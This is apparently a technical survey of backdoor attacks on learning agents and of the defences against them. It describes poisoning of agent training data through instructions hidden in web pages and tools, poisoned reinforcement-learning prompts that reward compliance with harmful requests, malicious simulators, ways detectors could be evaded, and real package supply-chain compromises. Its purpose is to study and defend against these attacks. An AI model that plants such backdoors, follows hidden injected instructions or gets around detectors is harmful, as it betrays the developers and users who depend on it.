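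Direct poisoning had a sharp threshold on the customer-service tasks. Of about 4,000 records, poisoning 40 had no effect and poisoning 80 gave a success rate of 1 per cent, but poisoning 100 gave 97 per cent. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, the researchers' summary for a general audience, gives a success rate of over 80 per cent from poisoning as little as 2 per cent of the data. On the customer-service tasks, 2 per cent is 80 records, which gave only 1 per cent success. Poisoning 1 per cent of the data was enough for 99 per cent success on the web tasks.

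The environment route most resembles a malicious simulator. Without editing the dataset directly, the attacker controls a tool or a web page and hides text in it that instructs the teacher to leak the data. When the teacher complies, the program records the leak as part of a successful task, and the student learns to copy it. In the customer-service data, 5 per cent of records were poisoned, and the students leaked information in 100 per cent of triggered tasks. In the web data, the figures were 2.3 per cent and 91.7 per cent.

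The trigger in these tests was the hidden instruction itself, so an untrained student might have obeyed it anyway. Boisvert and colleagues found that an untrained student obeyed it 17 per cent of the time on the customer-service tasks and 41 per cent on the web tasks. Most of the effect therefore came from the poisoned records. But the students learned to follow a malicious instruction more reliably, which is less surprising than a robot learning to accelerate when it sees a foam plus sign.

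The best of four filters caught 69 per cent of the poisoned web records but left 372 in place. The researchers point out that this is more than the 225 at which direct poisoning first had any effect, though a first effect falls far short of a reliable backdoor.

The researchers used reinforcement learning only afterwards, to try to remove the backdoor. They took a student that had been backdoored by direct poisoning and trained it on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. Its success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, but the attack success rate stayed at 99.6 per cent. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the agent never lost a reward for obeying it.

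Two other experiments also place the poison outside the reinforcement-learning environment. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), the attackers use imitation learning to plant a backdoor in a coding agent. This training makes the agent worse at ordinary tasks, so they then use reinforcement learning to restore its performance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) puts the poison in the model's pretraining text and reports that ordinary prose is enough to plant a backdoor in a command-line agent, even when the developer's later training is clean.

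### Poisoned questions with an honest checker

Much recent training of language models does use reinforcement learning, with a program that checks the answers automatically. The model might solve a mathematics problem and receive a reward of 1 if the final number is right. The usual algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

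A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Answers with a positive A become more likely, and those with a negative A less likely.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data, because it uses no human judgements of which answer is better. That is true of preference data, but an attacker could still poison the questions. The same paper notes that Blagoev and colleagues had already poisoned GRPO in a network where untrusted machines generate the answers.

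In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the questions but not the checker. Each of their prompts combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and adds rules and examples in which a refusal ends the reply. A model that refuses therefore never gets to the problem and receives no reward, while one that complies and solves the problem receives 1. If two of eight answers do this and the other six refuse, the two have an advantage A of 1.73 and the refusals have −0.58, so training pushes the model towards complying.

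The researchers mixed 200 such prompts into training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science and programming. The five models trained on these sets gave harmful responses to between 60.5 and 76.3 per cent of triggered requests, compared with 10.7 to 25.8 per cent for models trained on clean data alone. Their accuracy on ordinary problems stayed within 1.4 points of the clean models' accuracy. The figure of 200 understates the scale of the attack, because five passes with eight answers per prompt produce 8,000 poisoned answers.

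In Markov decision process terms, the prompt is the initial state, each piece of text the model writes is an action, and the transition adds that text to what came before. Guo and colleagues changed the initial state of some episodes rather than the transitions, which Daze changes. Their attacker also supplies the correct answers that the checker uses, so it knows in advance what will earn a reward. The trigger is a long set of instructions that pushes the model towards compliance even without training, which makes it less like a secret signal than the triggers in robotics.

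No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a language model by altering how its environment responds during reinforcement learning. The question matters because developers train such models in environments that others wrote, but the evidence so far comes from imitation and from poisoned questions. Incidents in which agents broke out of a test environment show what the agents did to their surroundings, but don't show whether anyone had tampered with their training.

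### Which component has to be trusted

A user who writes the simulator in-house and computes every reward correctly is safe from Daze, but not from SCAB or poisoned questions. In both of those attacks, the rewards are genuine, but the attacker arranges for the unwanted behaviour to earn more of them. Checking the rewards would expose TrojanentRL, which falsifies them, but not the other attacks in this section.

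Retraining also doesn't help unless it replaces the part that carries the backdoor. Training a new policy from scratch removes edited weights, but the backdoor returns if the user keeps the same opponent, buffer, recorded demonstrations or questions. Continuing to train an old policy on clean tasks is even less effective, because those tasks seldom contain the trigger. It left most of SCAB's effect and nearly all of the backdoor that Boisvert and colleagues planted.

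The user therefore has to trust every supplied part that influences what the agent experiences, what the learning algorithm records, or the final weights, but some parts carry less risk than others. An opponent delivered as plain network weights cannot carry out SCAB in its published form, and a teacher that ignores instructions hidden in web pages produces no poisoned records. In both cases, the user can restrict what an untrusted part can do without first verifying that it is trustworthy.

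## Tests that look for a backdoor in the trained agent

A user who cannot trust everything that went into training an agent can still test the agent itself. Some tests check for a backdoor before the agent is deployed, and others run during deployment to detect when a trigger appears. Because both kinds examine the trained policy, they could in principle catch a backdoor regardless of how the attacker planted it. But most of them compare the agent with something known to be clean, which a user of a malicious simulator may not have.

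### Removing the trigger from the observation

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes filtering the agent's observations without changing the agent. The user records states from a clean environment and computes the directions in which they vary, which define the "safe subspace". A program then removes everything outside that subspace from each observation before it reaches the agent.

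Suppose the corridor agent sees two numbers, its cell and the brightness of the red lamp. In clean runs the brightness is always 0, so only the cell number varies. When the lamp comes on in cell 4, projecting the observation (4, 1) onto the cell-number direction gives (4, 0), and the agent walks on.

The method works only if the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. If the lamp were sometimes lit in normal use, the filter would let it through. The filter may also remove details the agent needs, and later test results differ on how much this lowers the agent's score. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *BehaviorGuard* that filtered agents scored 212 on Breakout without any trigger, compared with 445 for unfiltered ones. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *Plan2Cleanse* a drop of only 6 per cent on Breakout, though they stopped each game after 550 steps.

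*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies the idea to programs that control mobile-phone networks. The user runs the suspect program in a controlled test cell before live use and records 2,048 clean states. Recovery from the attack was still 100 per cent when the researchers used only eight clean states. They also require the trigger to lie entirely outside the safe subspace, so the 100 per cent figure applies only to triggers of that kind.

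### Reconstructing the trigger, or watching the neurons

Three defences from 2023 and 2024 try to identify the trigger and then train the agent to stop responding to it. PolicyCleanse, which is for competitive games, trains an opponent to find sequences of moves that make the suspect agent lose reward. SHINE reconstructs the trigger as a patch in the image and retrains the policy to ignore it. BIRD also reconstructs the trigger, then fine-tunes the policy to suppress the neurons involved. SHINE and BIRD mostly failed against InfrectroRL's edited weights.

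All three rely on unusual rewards to recognise the trigger, which makes them weaker against attacks that keep rewards in the normal range. The trigger lowers the agent's performance, and Yu and colleagues measured the fraction of this loss that each defence recovered, where 1 means full recovery. SHINE scored 1.07 and BIRD 0.88 against ordinary attacks, but they scored 0.72 and 0.64 against an attack modelled on Q-Incept that uses bounded rewards.

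Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results, despite running its official code and exchanging several emails with its first author. They left it out of their comparison.

*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas et al., 2024) addresses triggers that look like an ordinary part of the scene, which a filter on observations would let through. Its detector monitors the activity of neurons in the policy network and raises an alarm when the pattern is unlike the one in clean runs. The user therefore needs clean runs and access to the network's neurons.

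### Watching the agent's actions

BehaviorGuard ignores the trigger and looks for its effect on the agent's choices. The user first runs the agent in clean conditions and records, for each action k, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the probability that the policy gives it. At each later step, the program computes a drift score from the current probabilities p:

drift = ½ · Σ ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)², summed over the actions.

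For example, an agent might have two actions with clean mean probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, each is one standard deviation from its mean, and the score is ½(1² + 1²) = 1. If a trigger pushes the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95, each is 6.5 standard deviations from its mean, and the score is ½(6.5² + 6.5²) = 42.25.

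To judge a whole run, the program combines the average drift with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean runs. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so it will falsely flag about one clean run in twenty.

The same program can intervene while the agent is working. If the drift score stays above the 95th percentile of clean steps for five steps in a row, the program replaces the agent's action half the time. If the steps were independent, a clean agent would produce such a sequence by chance about three times in ten million, but consecutive steps resemble each other, so the true rate must be higher. Because the program waits for five such steps, it does not respond to a trigger visible for fewer than five.

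Yu and colleagues tested the detector against three versions of TrojDRL on four Atari games, against an attack on teams of cooperating agents, and against BackdooRL, in which an opponent's moves are the trigger. For the Atari games they report an AUC above 0.90. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On three competitive tasks, with the threshold set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of clean episodes, the detector caught 88 to 92 per cent of triggered ones. Detection on these tasks fell to between 45 and 52 per cent without an additional measure of how abruptly the drift changes.

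When triggers are rare, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose an attacker shows the trigger in one episode out of 1,000. Over 100,000 episodes, a detector that catches 90 per cent of triggers raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 11 out of 12 alarms are false.

The results for blocking the backdoor are better than the method would suggest. With the trigger present, agents scored 33 on Breakout without the defence and 518 with it, more than the 445 they scored with no trigger. Yet the replacement action is the most common clean action at that time step, regardless of what is happening in the game. It is hard to see why actions chosen this way would keep the paddle under the ball, so an independent replication would be valuable.

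The drift score can also miss a normal action taken at the wrong moment, because it compares each step with an average over all states. A hypothetical agent might always be certain of its choice, going straight in 70 per cent of states and turning in the other 30. The mean probabilities are again 0.7 and 0.3, but the standard deviation is now 0.46. Every turn scores 2.33, and since turns make up 30 per cent of clean steps, the 95th percentile is also 2.33. A trigger that makes the agent turn at the wrong moment produces the same score, so the test does not flag it. The test might also miss the backdoor in the crossing robot attacked with Daze, since its target action is also a normal one.

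*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem by judging each action together with the state in which the agent took it. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance along with each prediction. The variance is small for cases similar to the model's training data and large for unfamiliar ones. The model learns from episodes in a clean environment, and the program then treats a large variance at any later step as a possible sign of a backdoor. The model takes complete episodes as input, so the program inserts the current step into recorded episodes instead of waiting for the current one to end.

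Across seven games, the average AUC was 0.856 for triggers added to the observation and 0.859 for triggers made of an opponent's moves. Guo and Huang prove that the variance for normal steps falls towards zero as the user records more clean episodes. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that triggered steps will score high, so the evidence that the test detects triggers is experimental.

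### Searching for the trigger

Plan2Cleanse tries to set off the backdoor before anyone else does, using Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method also used in programs that play Go. The search simulates how the suspect agent responds to different sequences of moves by an opponent, and focuses more on sequences that have already reduced the agent's reward. A sequence counts as a trigger only if replaying it produces a clear failure. For a simulated humanoid this means a fall, and for a four-legged body called Ant it means a loss of reward far outside the range that 500 random sequences cause.

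Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in ten agents for each of these bodies and in controllers for a simulated mobile-phone network. They then ran the search from 500 random starting points, with up to 1,000 episodes each. The table gives the percentage of searches that found at least one trigger. The three network rows differ in how readily the backdoor responds to its trigger.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
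|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Ant | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
| Network, responds readily | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Network, responds moderately | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Network, rarely responds | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

PolicyCleanse has a large advantage over random search everywhere except on Ant, where random moves succeeded almost as often. Either Ant's triggers are easy to hit by accident, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or some of these failures are ordinary weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. Their search found no triggers in clean agents, which counts against the second explanation. But they do not say how many clean agents they searched, so the false-alarm rate could still be appreciable.

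A search can also miss a trigger, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend repeating the search from different starting points. A search that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds something, especially when the trigger is as specific as a foam plus sign at a certain distance from a camera.

For Atari games, the program instead divides each image into 49 squares, paints over them one at a time, and checks whether the agent's action changes. In tests on agents attacked with the SleeperNets method, between 70 and 94 per cent of the informative images pointed to the square with the trigger. For a clean agent shown the same trigger, no square accounted for more than half of the informative images. However, the trigger was already present in one image out of ten, so this version can only locate a trigger that someone is already showing the agent.

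Once the program has found a trigger, it can also protect the agent while it runs, by simulating several alternative actions whenever the trigger appears and picking the best. The humanoid won 34.7 per cent of its matches under attack without this protection and 53.3 per cent with it, compared with 47.0 per cent for a clean agent. The Ant agent won only 31.3 per cent with this protection, less than the 40.3 per cent it won after repair by PolicyCleanse. Each replanned action for the humanoid took about 2,000 simulated steps, so the user needs a fast and reasonably accurate simulator while the agent is running.

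### What each test needs

Chen and colleagues list SHINE, PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse as methods that do not need clean data. All three methods still need an environment that returns accurate results for the agent's actions, because they look for falling rewards. The table includes this requirement.

| Method | What it examines | Access to the network's weights | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
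| Safe subspace | Observations | Not needed | Recorded clean states |
| BIRD | Rewards and neurons | Needed | Clean data |
| SHINE | Rewards and images | Needed | The environment used for retraining |
| PolicyCleanse | Rewards in games against an opponent | Needed | The environment used for the search |
| Vyas and colleagues' detector | Neural activity | Needed | Clean runs |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities | Not needed | Clean runs |
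| PolicyGuard | States and actions together | Not needed | A clean environment |
| Plan2Cleanse | Rewards; in Atari games, changes of action | Not needed | The simulator used for the search |

### Testing an agent from a malicious simulator

Rathbun and colleagues argue that no existing defence applies directly to Daze, because a user whose environment is malicious has no clean data to compare with. They did not test this by running a detector on their agents. The tests of BehaviorGuard and Plan2Cleanse did not include Daze. In the closest tests, BehaviorGuard restored all of the performance lost to an attack modelled on Q-Incept, and Plan2Cleanse was run on agents attacked with SleeperNets. In both cases, however, the researchers had a faithful environment to test the agents in.

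How well the tests would work without a clean environment has to be inferred, and the answer differs from method to method. Suppose the user records "clean" runs of the trained agent inside a Daze simulator that still shows the trigger on 1 per cent of steps. BehaviorGuard's baseline would then include some triggered steps. In the example with means of 0.7 and 0.3, this would raise the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.12 and lower the score of a triggered step from 42.25 to about 29. That score is still far above normal, so a little contamination would do this test little harm.

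The Gaussian process is more vulnerable. According to Guo and Huang's theorem, its variance approaches zero for any step drawn from the same distribution as the recorded data. If those data include triggered steps, then with enough recording the test stops flagging the trigger. The safe subspace has a similar problem, because a lamp lit in one recorded state out of 100 adds a direction of variation that the filter might keep.

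A search for falling rewards could fail for another reason, though this is also an inference. Because a Daze simulator does not execute the target action, the corridor agent loses only one step in the simulator when it obeys the red lamp, whereas in a real corridor it would earn nothing for as long as the lamp was lit. A search for large losses may therefore miss a working backdoor.

This blindness applies only to triggers that the simulator itself shows or recognises. If the user's own program adds the lamp after the observation has left the simulator, the published version of Daze treats the step as ordinary and executes "stay", so the loss becomes visible. A test can also ignore what happens next and compare only the actions the agent chooses with and without a pattern, as Plan2Cleanse does for Atari games. That test used 1,000 images, about 100 of them with the trigger. At the rate Daze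 used for Atari games, 0.3 per cent, a user would need about 33,000 images to collect about 100 with the trigger.

Trying to remove the backdoor by training the agent in the same simulator is likely to fail, because that training would teach it to obey the trigger again. SHINE, BIRD and PolicyCleanse all end with a round of training, which the user would have to run outside that simulator.

Clean data is also less scarce than Rathbun and colleagues suggest, at least in robotics. A user who owns the robot can record clean runs on the hardware, where no trigger appears unless the attacker introduces one. A robot that records a state every 0.05 seconds would collect the 2,048 states used by *ORAN-DEFEND* in under two minutes, although such a short recording would cover few situations. BehaviorGuard's baseline took 1,000 episodes, which would be nearly 17 hours of recording at a minute each.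 Even a short trial with an unverified policy may be unacceptable for agents that control reactors or water plants, and their users depend much more on the simulator.

Even with clean data, a test could miss a backdoor, because attackers who know how the test works can design around it. Rathbun and colleagues report that attackers have evaded some earlier defences, including BIRD and the filter on observations. Yu and colleagues leave to future work the case of attackers who deliberately keep the drift small, so BehaviorGuard's detection rates apply only to attackers who were not trying to avoid it.

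### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptography limits what any such test can achieve. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker who trains a classifier for someone else can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find (*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, 2022). A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and a policy that picks from a short list of actions has the same form.

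Their first construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can use to check who wrote a message but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. For almost every input, the check fails and the model gives its normal answer. The attacker, who has the key, can slightly change an input so that it contains a valid signature, and the model then gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find any input on which this model differs from the original, which is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

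A tester who could read the network's code might still notice the signature check. The second construction prevents this for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker runs the normal training method on the real training data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from a clean one, even with all its weights and the training data.

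No detector is therefore guaranteed to catch every backdoor. But these proofs assume that the attacker produces the finished network. When only the simulator is untrusted, the user chooses the network's design, draws its random starting weights and runs the learning algorithm. A developer using Daze therefore cannot insert a signature check and can only hope that the agent learns the backdoor from thousands of examples.

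A backdoor learned this way is probably cruder than one built from cryptography. The crossing robot had to respond to a piece of foam that its simulator had only approximated, so its trigger must cover a range of similar shapes. A search is more likely to find one of those shapes than a single secret code. A cryptographic signature would also become invalid if camera noise changed one of its digits, and trial and error seems very unlikely to teach a network to verify signatures. The proofs therefore do not show that Daze is undetectable, though they would apply to a cloud provider that trains the agent as well as running the simulator.

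## How simulators reach their users, and what provenance checks can establish

Most tests for a backdoor need an environment that the user can trust, so it matters where a simulator came from and whether anyone altered it. Provenance is a verifiable record of who made the software, what source they used and how they built it. It can help a user detect a tampered copy of an honest simulator. But if the developer built the backdoor in, as Daze's threat model assumes, the record will be accurate even though the simulator is malicious.

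### Where the code comes from

Much of the software for training agents, including MuJoCo and Gymnasium, reaches users through the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry where anyone can publish. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), people create 700 to 800 new projects there every day. Staff and volunteers remove malware when they find it, but PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) makes clear that users must review packages themselves before installing them.

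Some users copy source code from a repository such as GitHub. Some commercial simulators come only as compiled programs, which are much harder to inspect than source code. With a cloud service, the simulator runs on the provider's machines, so the user receives states but has no file to check. Rathbun and colleagues name cloud providers as possible attackers alongside developers.

Simulators also load scene and robot files, which often come from a different source than the simulator. A file that makes a robot lighter or a floor more slippery changes the transitions, as a change to the physics engine would. But a file that only lists shapes and masses cannot carry out Daze, because it cannot react to the action the agent chooses. An attacker would need a file format that allows scripts or plug-ins.

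Newer hubs let users load a stranger's environment with one line of code. Hugging Face's *Loading Environments from the Hub* describes one of them, EnvHub, a feature of the robot-learning library LeRobot. A developer uploads a repository containing a file called env.py, which the user's program downloads and runs. LeRobot does this only if the user turns on trust_remote_code, an option that is off by default. This option requires the user's consent but does not verify anything about the code.

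Unless the user asks for a particular version, EnvHub loads the latest code on the repository's main branch, so the same line can run different code next week. Hugging Face recommends but does not require that users read env.py first, check what else it installs, "pin" the environment to a specific commit (a fixed snapshot of the repository), and run untrusted code in a container or virtual machine.

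OpenEnv is an experimental framework for environments that run as separate servers. Hugging Face's *Auto-Discovery* describes how it loads an environment from a Space, an application that Hugging Face hosts. OpenEnv finds the Space's address, checks that the server is running, installs a package from the Space's repository, and connects. Before installing, it warns that the code comes from the internet and asks the user to confirm, but the user can turn off the confirmation prompt. None of these steps checks that the running server matches the published source.

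Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* presents the framework's isolation as a way to run untrusted code written by the agent. The same isolation can keep an untrusted environment from accessing the training program's memory, but the installed package still runs on the user's machine, and no sandbox would stop Daze.

The company Prime Intellect runs the Environments Hub, mainly for training language models. According to its *Create & Upload Environment*, anyone can install an uploaded environment unless its author marks it as private. *Install & Use Environment* explains that users get the latest version by default, can ask for a specific one, and can download the source code to inspect it. The documented installation steps do not include checking a signature.

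Environments on this hub can also depend on code from other websites. As a security measure, the installer uv normally restricts such dependencies when a registry package declares them. The hub works around this by passing them to uv as if the user had requested them directly. In Prime Intellect's own example, the dependency is a GitHub repository with no commit specified, so a user who pins the environment to version 0.1.3 would still get whatever code that repository contains on the day of installation.

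On both EnvHub and the Environments Hub, whoever writes an environment normally supplies its rewards as well as its transitions. Prime Intellect lists reward functions among the parts that developers write. An attacker on either hub could therefore use the older reward-based attacks as well as Daze.

Rathbun and colleagues present Daze as a wrapper, a layer of code that surrounds an unmodified simulator and handles each action before the simulator does. An environment file could therefore load a genuine copy of the MuJoCo physics engine and still be malicious. Checking MuJoCo's package would not reveal the malicious code, so a provenance check has to cover every layer between the agent and the engine.

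### Hashes and version locks

Attackers have repeatedly used package registries and source repositories to spread malware. The packages in the four cases below are not simulators, so the cases are evidence only of how altered software reaches users and what each kind of check can catch.

The simplest check uses a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. A lock file lists the version and hash of every package a project uses, and the installer refuses any file whose hash does not match, a protection that a list of version numbers alone does not give.

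In December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the PyPI registry. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, kept a package with the same name in its own registry for nightly (daily test) builds. Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year* explains that pip, the standard installer, gave PyPI precedence, so users' machines installed the malicious package. PyTorch Foundation's *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* (2022) told everyone who had installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between those dates to remove it.

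A lock file with hashes from before Christmas would have rejected the false torchtriton, though such a file is of little use to people who want a new build every day. Some robot simulators have a similar set-up. For example, Hugging Face's installation instructions for LeIsaac, a set of simulated robot tasks on EnvHub, use NVIDIA's registry alongside PyPI. They also fetch LeIsaac's code from GitHub and its environment from EnvHub, without pinning either to a commit. To use the same trick on LeIsaac, an attacker would still need a package name that NVIDIA uses and nobody has registered on PyPI.

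A case from March 2026 shows how quickly a malicious release can spread when users don't pin package versions. LiteLLM is a library that lets programs call language models from many providers. Its publishing token, a password that lets a program upload new versions, leaked through a compromise of the security scanner Trivy. Attackers used the token to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of these versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. Three days later, the same campaign reached Telnyx, a telephone-services library, which was exposed for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

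The size of the LiteLLM attack is uncertain. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Another count differs, mainly because it assumes a different exposure time. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations automatically used the newest version, and Hnyk found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM had not pinned it safely.

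A lock file would have protected these users only until they next updated it. *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*, from the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, explains that the malicious versions had valid hashes, since a hash only shows that a file matches the one recorded earlier. PyPI therefore also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided the malicious versions of both LiteLLM and Telnyx.

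### Signatures and release archives

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This protects users from someone who alters the file afterwards, but not from someone who has the private key.

The best-known example of this limit is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools used on many Linux systems. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that remote logins on his machines were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was giving errors. He traced both to a backdoor in the official XZ project. Liguori (2024) replied that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key, so even older releases might not be safe.

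Part of the backdoor existed only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributions use. Most of the rest was hidden in two compressed test files in the public repository, according to Freund's message as relayed by Patrakov (2024). Freund thought that the person who had added the files was either directly involved or the victim of a severe compromise. He considered a compromise less likely because that person had discussed supposed "fixes" for the resulting problems on several mailing lists (quoted in Delalande, 2024).

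Comparing the release archives with the repository would have exposed the first part, but release archives often contain generated files for legitimate reasons, so a difference alone might not have alarmed anyone. After XZ, PyPI advised projects not to let contributors add compiled programs or other files that people cannot read. This advice is hard for a simulator project to follow because a simulator may need hundreds of 3D models and textures.

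Reproducible builds make the comparison more reliable. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Several people can then build a simulator independently and compare their hashes with the official file's. If the official file differs, something entered it after the source code was written. For XZ, this check would have exposed the backdoor only if the builders had started from the repository, because rebuilding from the altered archive would have reproduced it.

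### Build provenance

A signature can also identify the process that produced a file. Attestations are signed statements about how a piece of software was made, and in-toto is a common format for them. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that sets out, among other things, what an attestation about a build should contain. PyPI began accepting attestations in November 2024 and reported then that projects had already published more than 20,000 (PyPI, 2024). PyPI's *Introduction* describes two kinds: publish attestations, which show which authorised service uploaded a file, and SLSA provenance, which can trace a file to its original source.

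The signatures come from a system called Sigstore, which avoids long-lived keys. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* explains the steps. Suppose a simulator's developers build it with GitHub Actions, a service that runs build scripts automatically:

1. GitHub gives the running script a short-lived token that identifies the repository it belongs to.
2. The script creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and returns a certificate that ties the key to the repository.
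3. The script signs the package and can then throw the private key away.

A public log, Rekor, records each signature. PyPI treats an attestation as verified only with proof that the signature is in this log, so the project's developers can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

In December 2024, within weeks of this system's launch, attackers published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library. For the first two, they planted code in the cache, a store of files that GitHub Actions reuses between builds. The project's own build process then added a cryptocurrency miner to the package and signed the result. According to *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024), the attack was discovered after reports that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub. Another user had noticed the processor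 running at 100 per cent.

The attestations for the compromised Ultralytics packages correctly showed that the files came from the project's own build process. So it was misleading for the head of Ultralytics to say, as the security company Socket reported, that the attack appeared to have bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. The attestations helped investigators rule out a stolen publishing token and look for the fault in the repository or the build. But a user who checked the attestation before installing would have seen nothing wrong. Rebuilding the package from source without the poisoned cache would have revealed the extra code.

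The attackers uploaded the other two versions with an old publishing token that nobody had revoked. These files had no publish attestation and no matching activity in the repository. A user who expected an attestation on every release could have rejected them.

Few users make that check, partly because it is not automatic. PEP 740, the Python Enhancement Proposal that introduced attestations to the registry, did not recommend that installers such as pip verify them. Users can verify them by hand. The ONNX project, which maintains a common format for trained models, publishes a command that checks whether a package came unaltered from its repository, but the user has to know the right repository in advance.

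Attestations would not have helped LiteLLM's users either. PyPI ties them to its Trusted Publishers system, which gives an authorised build service short-lived permission to upload. LiteLLM adopted this system only after the attack, so its genuine versions had no attestations, and the lack of one did not distinguish a malicious version.

The last common tool, a software bill of materials, lists a program's components and their versions. It cannot show that any of them is safe, but it is useful after an attack, when a user needs to know which machines have a bad version. For simulators, it could show which physics engine a larger package contains, and which trained policies need rechecking if that engine turns out to be malicious.

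### When the developer is the attacker

The table compares these checks in three situations: someone alters a copy after release, someone takes over an honest project's build process or account, or the developer is malicious from the start.

| Check | Tampered copy | Compromised build or account | Malicious developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in a lock file | Detects the change, if the recorded hash is from a clean copy | Blocks the bad version until the user updates the lock file | Passes |
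| Signature with a long-lived key | Detects the change | Fails to detect it if the attacker has the key | Passes, and links the file to the developer's key |
| Build provenance | Detects the change | Reveals an upload from outside the usual build process, but not a corrupted build | Passes, and records the source repository |
| Reproducible build | Detects the change by comparison with an independent build | Reveals code added during the build, but not code added to the source | Passes if the published source contains the backdoor |
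| Software bill of materials | Does not detect it | Helps to find affected machines afterwards | Helps to find affected machines afterwards |

The third situation has happened with ordinary software. In November 2024, PyPI found that the maintainer of aiocpa, a package for cryptocurrency payments, was adding disguised code that sent users' credentials to an outside account. Signature checks could not have detected the attack, because the attacker was the person entitled to sign the package. They would fail for the same reason if a developer released a simulator containing Daze.

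Provenance still helps in that situation. If a user later finds a backdoor, the hash shows which version caused it and who else is at risk, and a public log makes it hard for the developer to deny having released it. This may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but a repository or account name may not identify a real person. Provenance also makes reading the code worthwhile, because if an expert has examined one commit and the build is reproducible, other users can confirm that they are running the same program.

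How quickly people caught some of these attacks is a poor guide to how long a malicious simulator would go undetected. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, users discovered the LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malware crashed their machines. The XZ backdoor slowed logins, and the miner in Ultralytics took up the whole processor. In all three cases, users noticed the side effects of malware doing something the software had no reason to do.

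Daze has few side effects of that kind. A cooldown works only if other people notice a problem within a few days, so it would probably offer little protection against a simulator containing Daze. Users might not discover the backdoor until a deployed robot encountered the trigger.

### Two European laws

Two European laws are relevant to this problem, although neither mentions simulators. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against attacks on their training data or on pre-trained components used in training. An agent learns from the experience a simulator generates, so that experience could reasonably be treated as training data, even though the simulator itself is not a pre-trained component. A developer of a high-risk robot would then have to consider the simulator as a possible source of poisoning.

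The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up a software bill of materials for the components each product contains. A delivery robot contains a trained policy but usually not the simulator used to train it. A manufacturer could therefore list every library on the robot and omit the simulator, even though it shaped the robot's behaviour.

### A record of the training run

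A separate record for each training run would close this gap. It should contain enough for someone else to establish which simulator trained the policy and to repeat what happened. At a minimum, it would include the following:

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Version, commit and hash of the engine, of every wrapper around it, and of the other packages they load | Links the policy to exact code, which others can examine or later find to be malicious |
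| Assets | Hashes of scene files, robot models and textures | A changed mass or surface alters the transitions even if the code is the same |
| Configuration | Time step, reward formula, and the type and range of any domain randomisation | Separates variation that the user asked for from variation that nobody requested |
| Random seeds | One for each parallel copy of the simulator, and one for the learning algorithm | Allows the same starting states and random changes to occur again |
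| Action log | Every action the agent chose, with the state before and after it | Allows a comparison between what the agent chose and what the simulator did |

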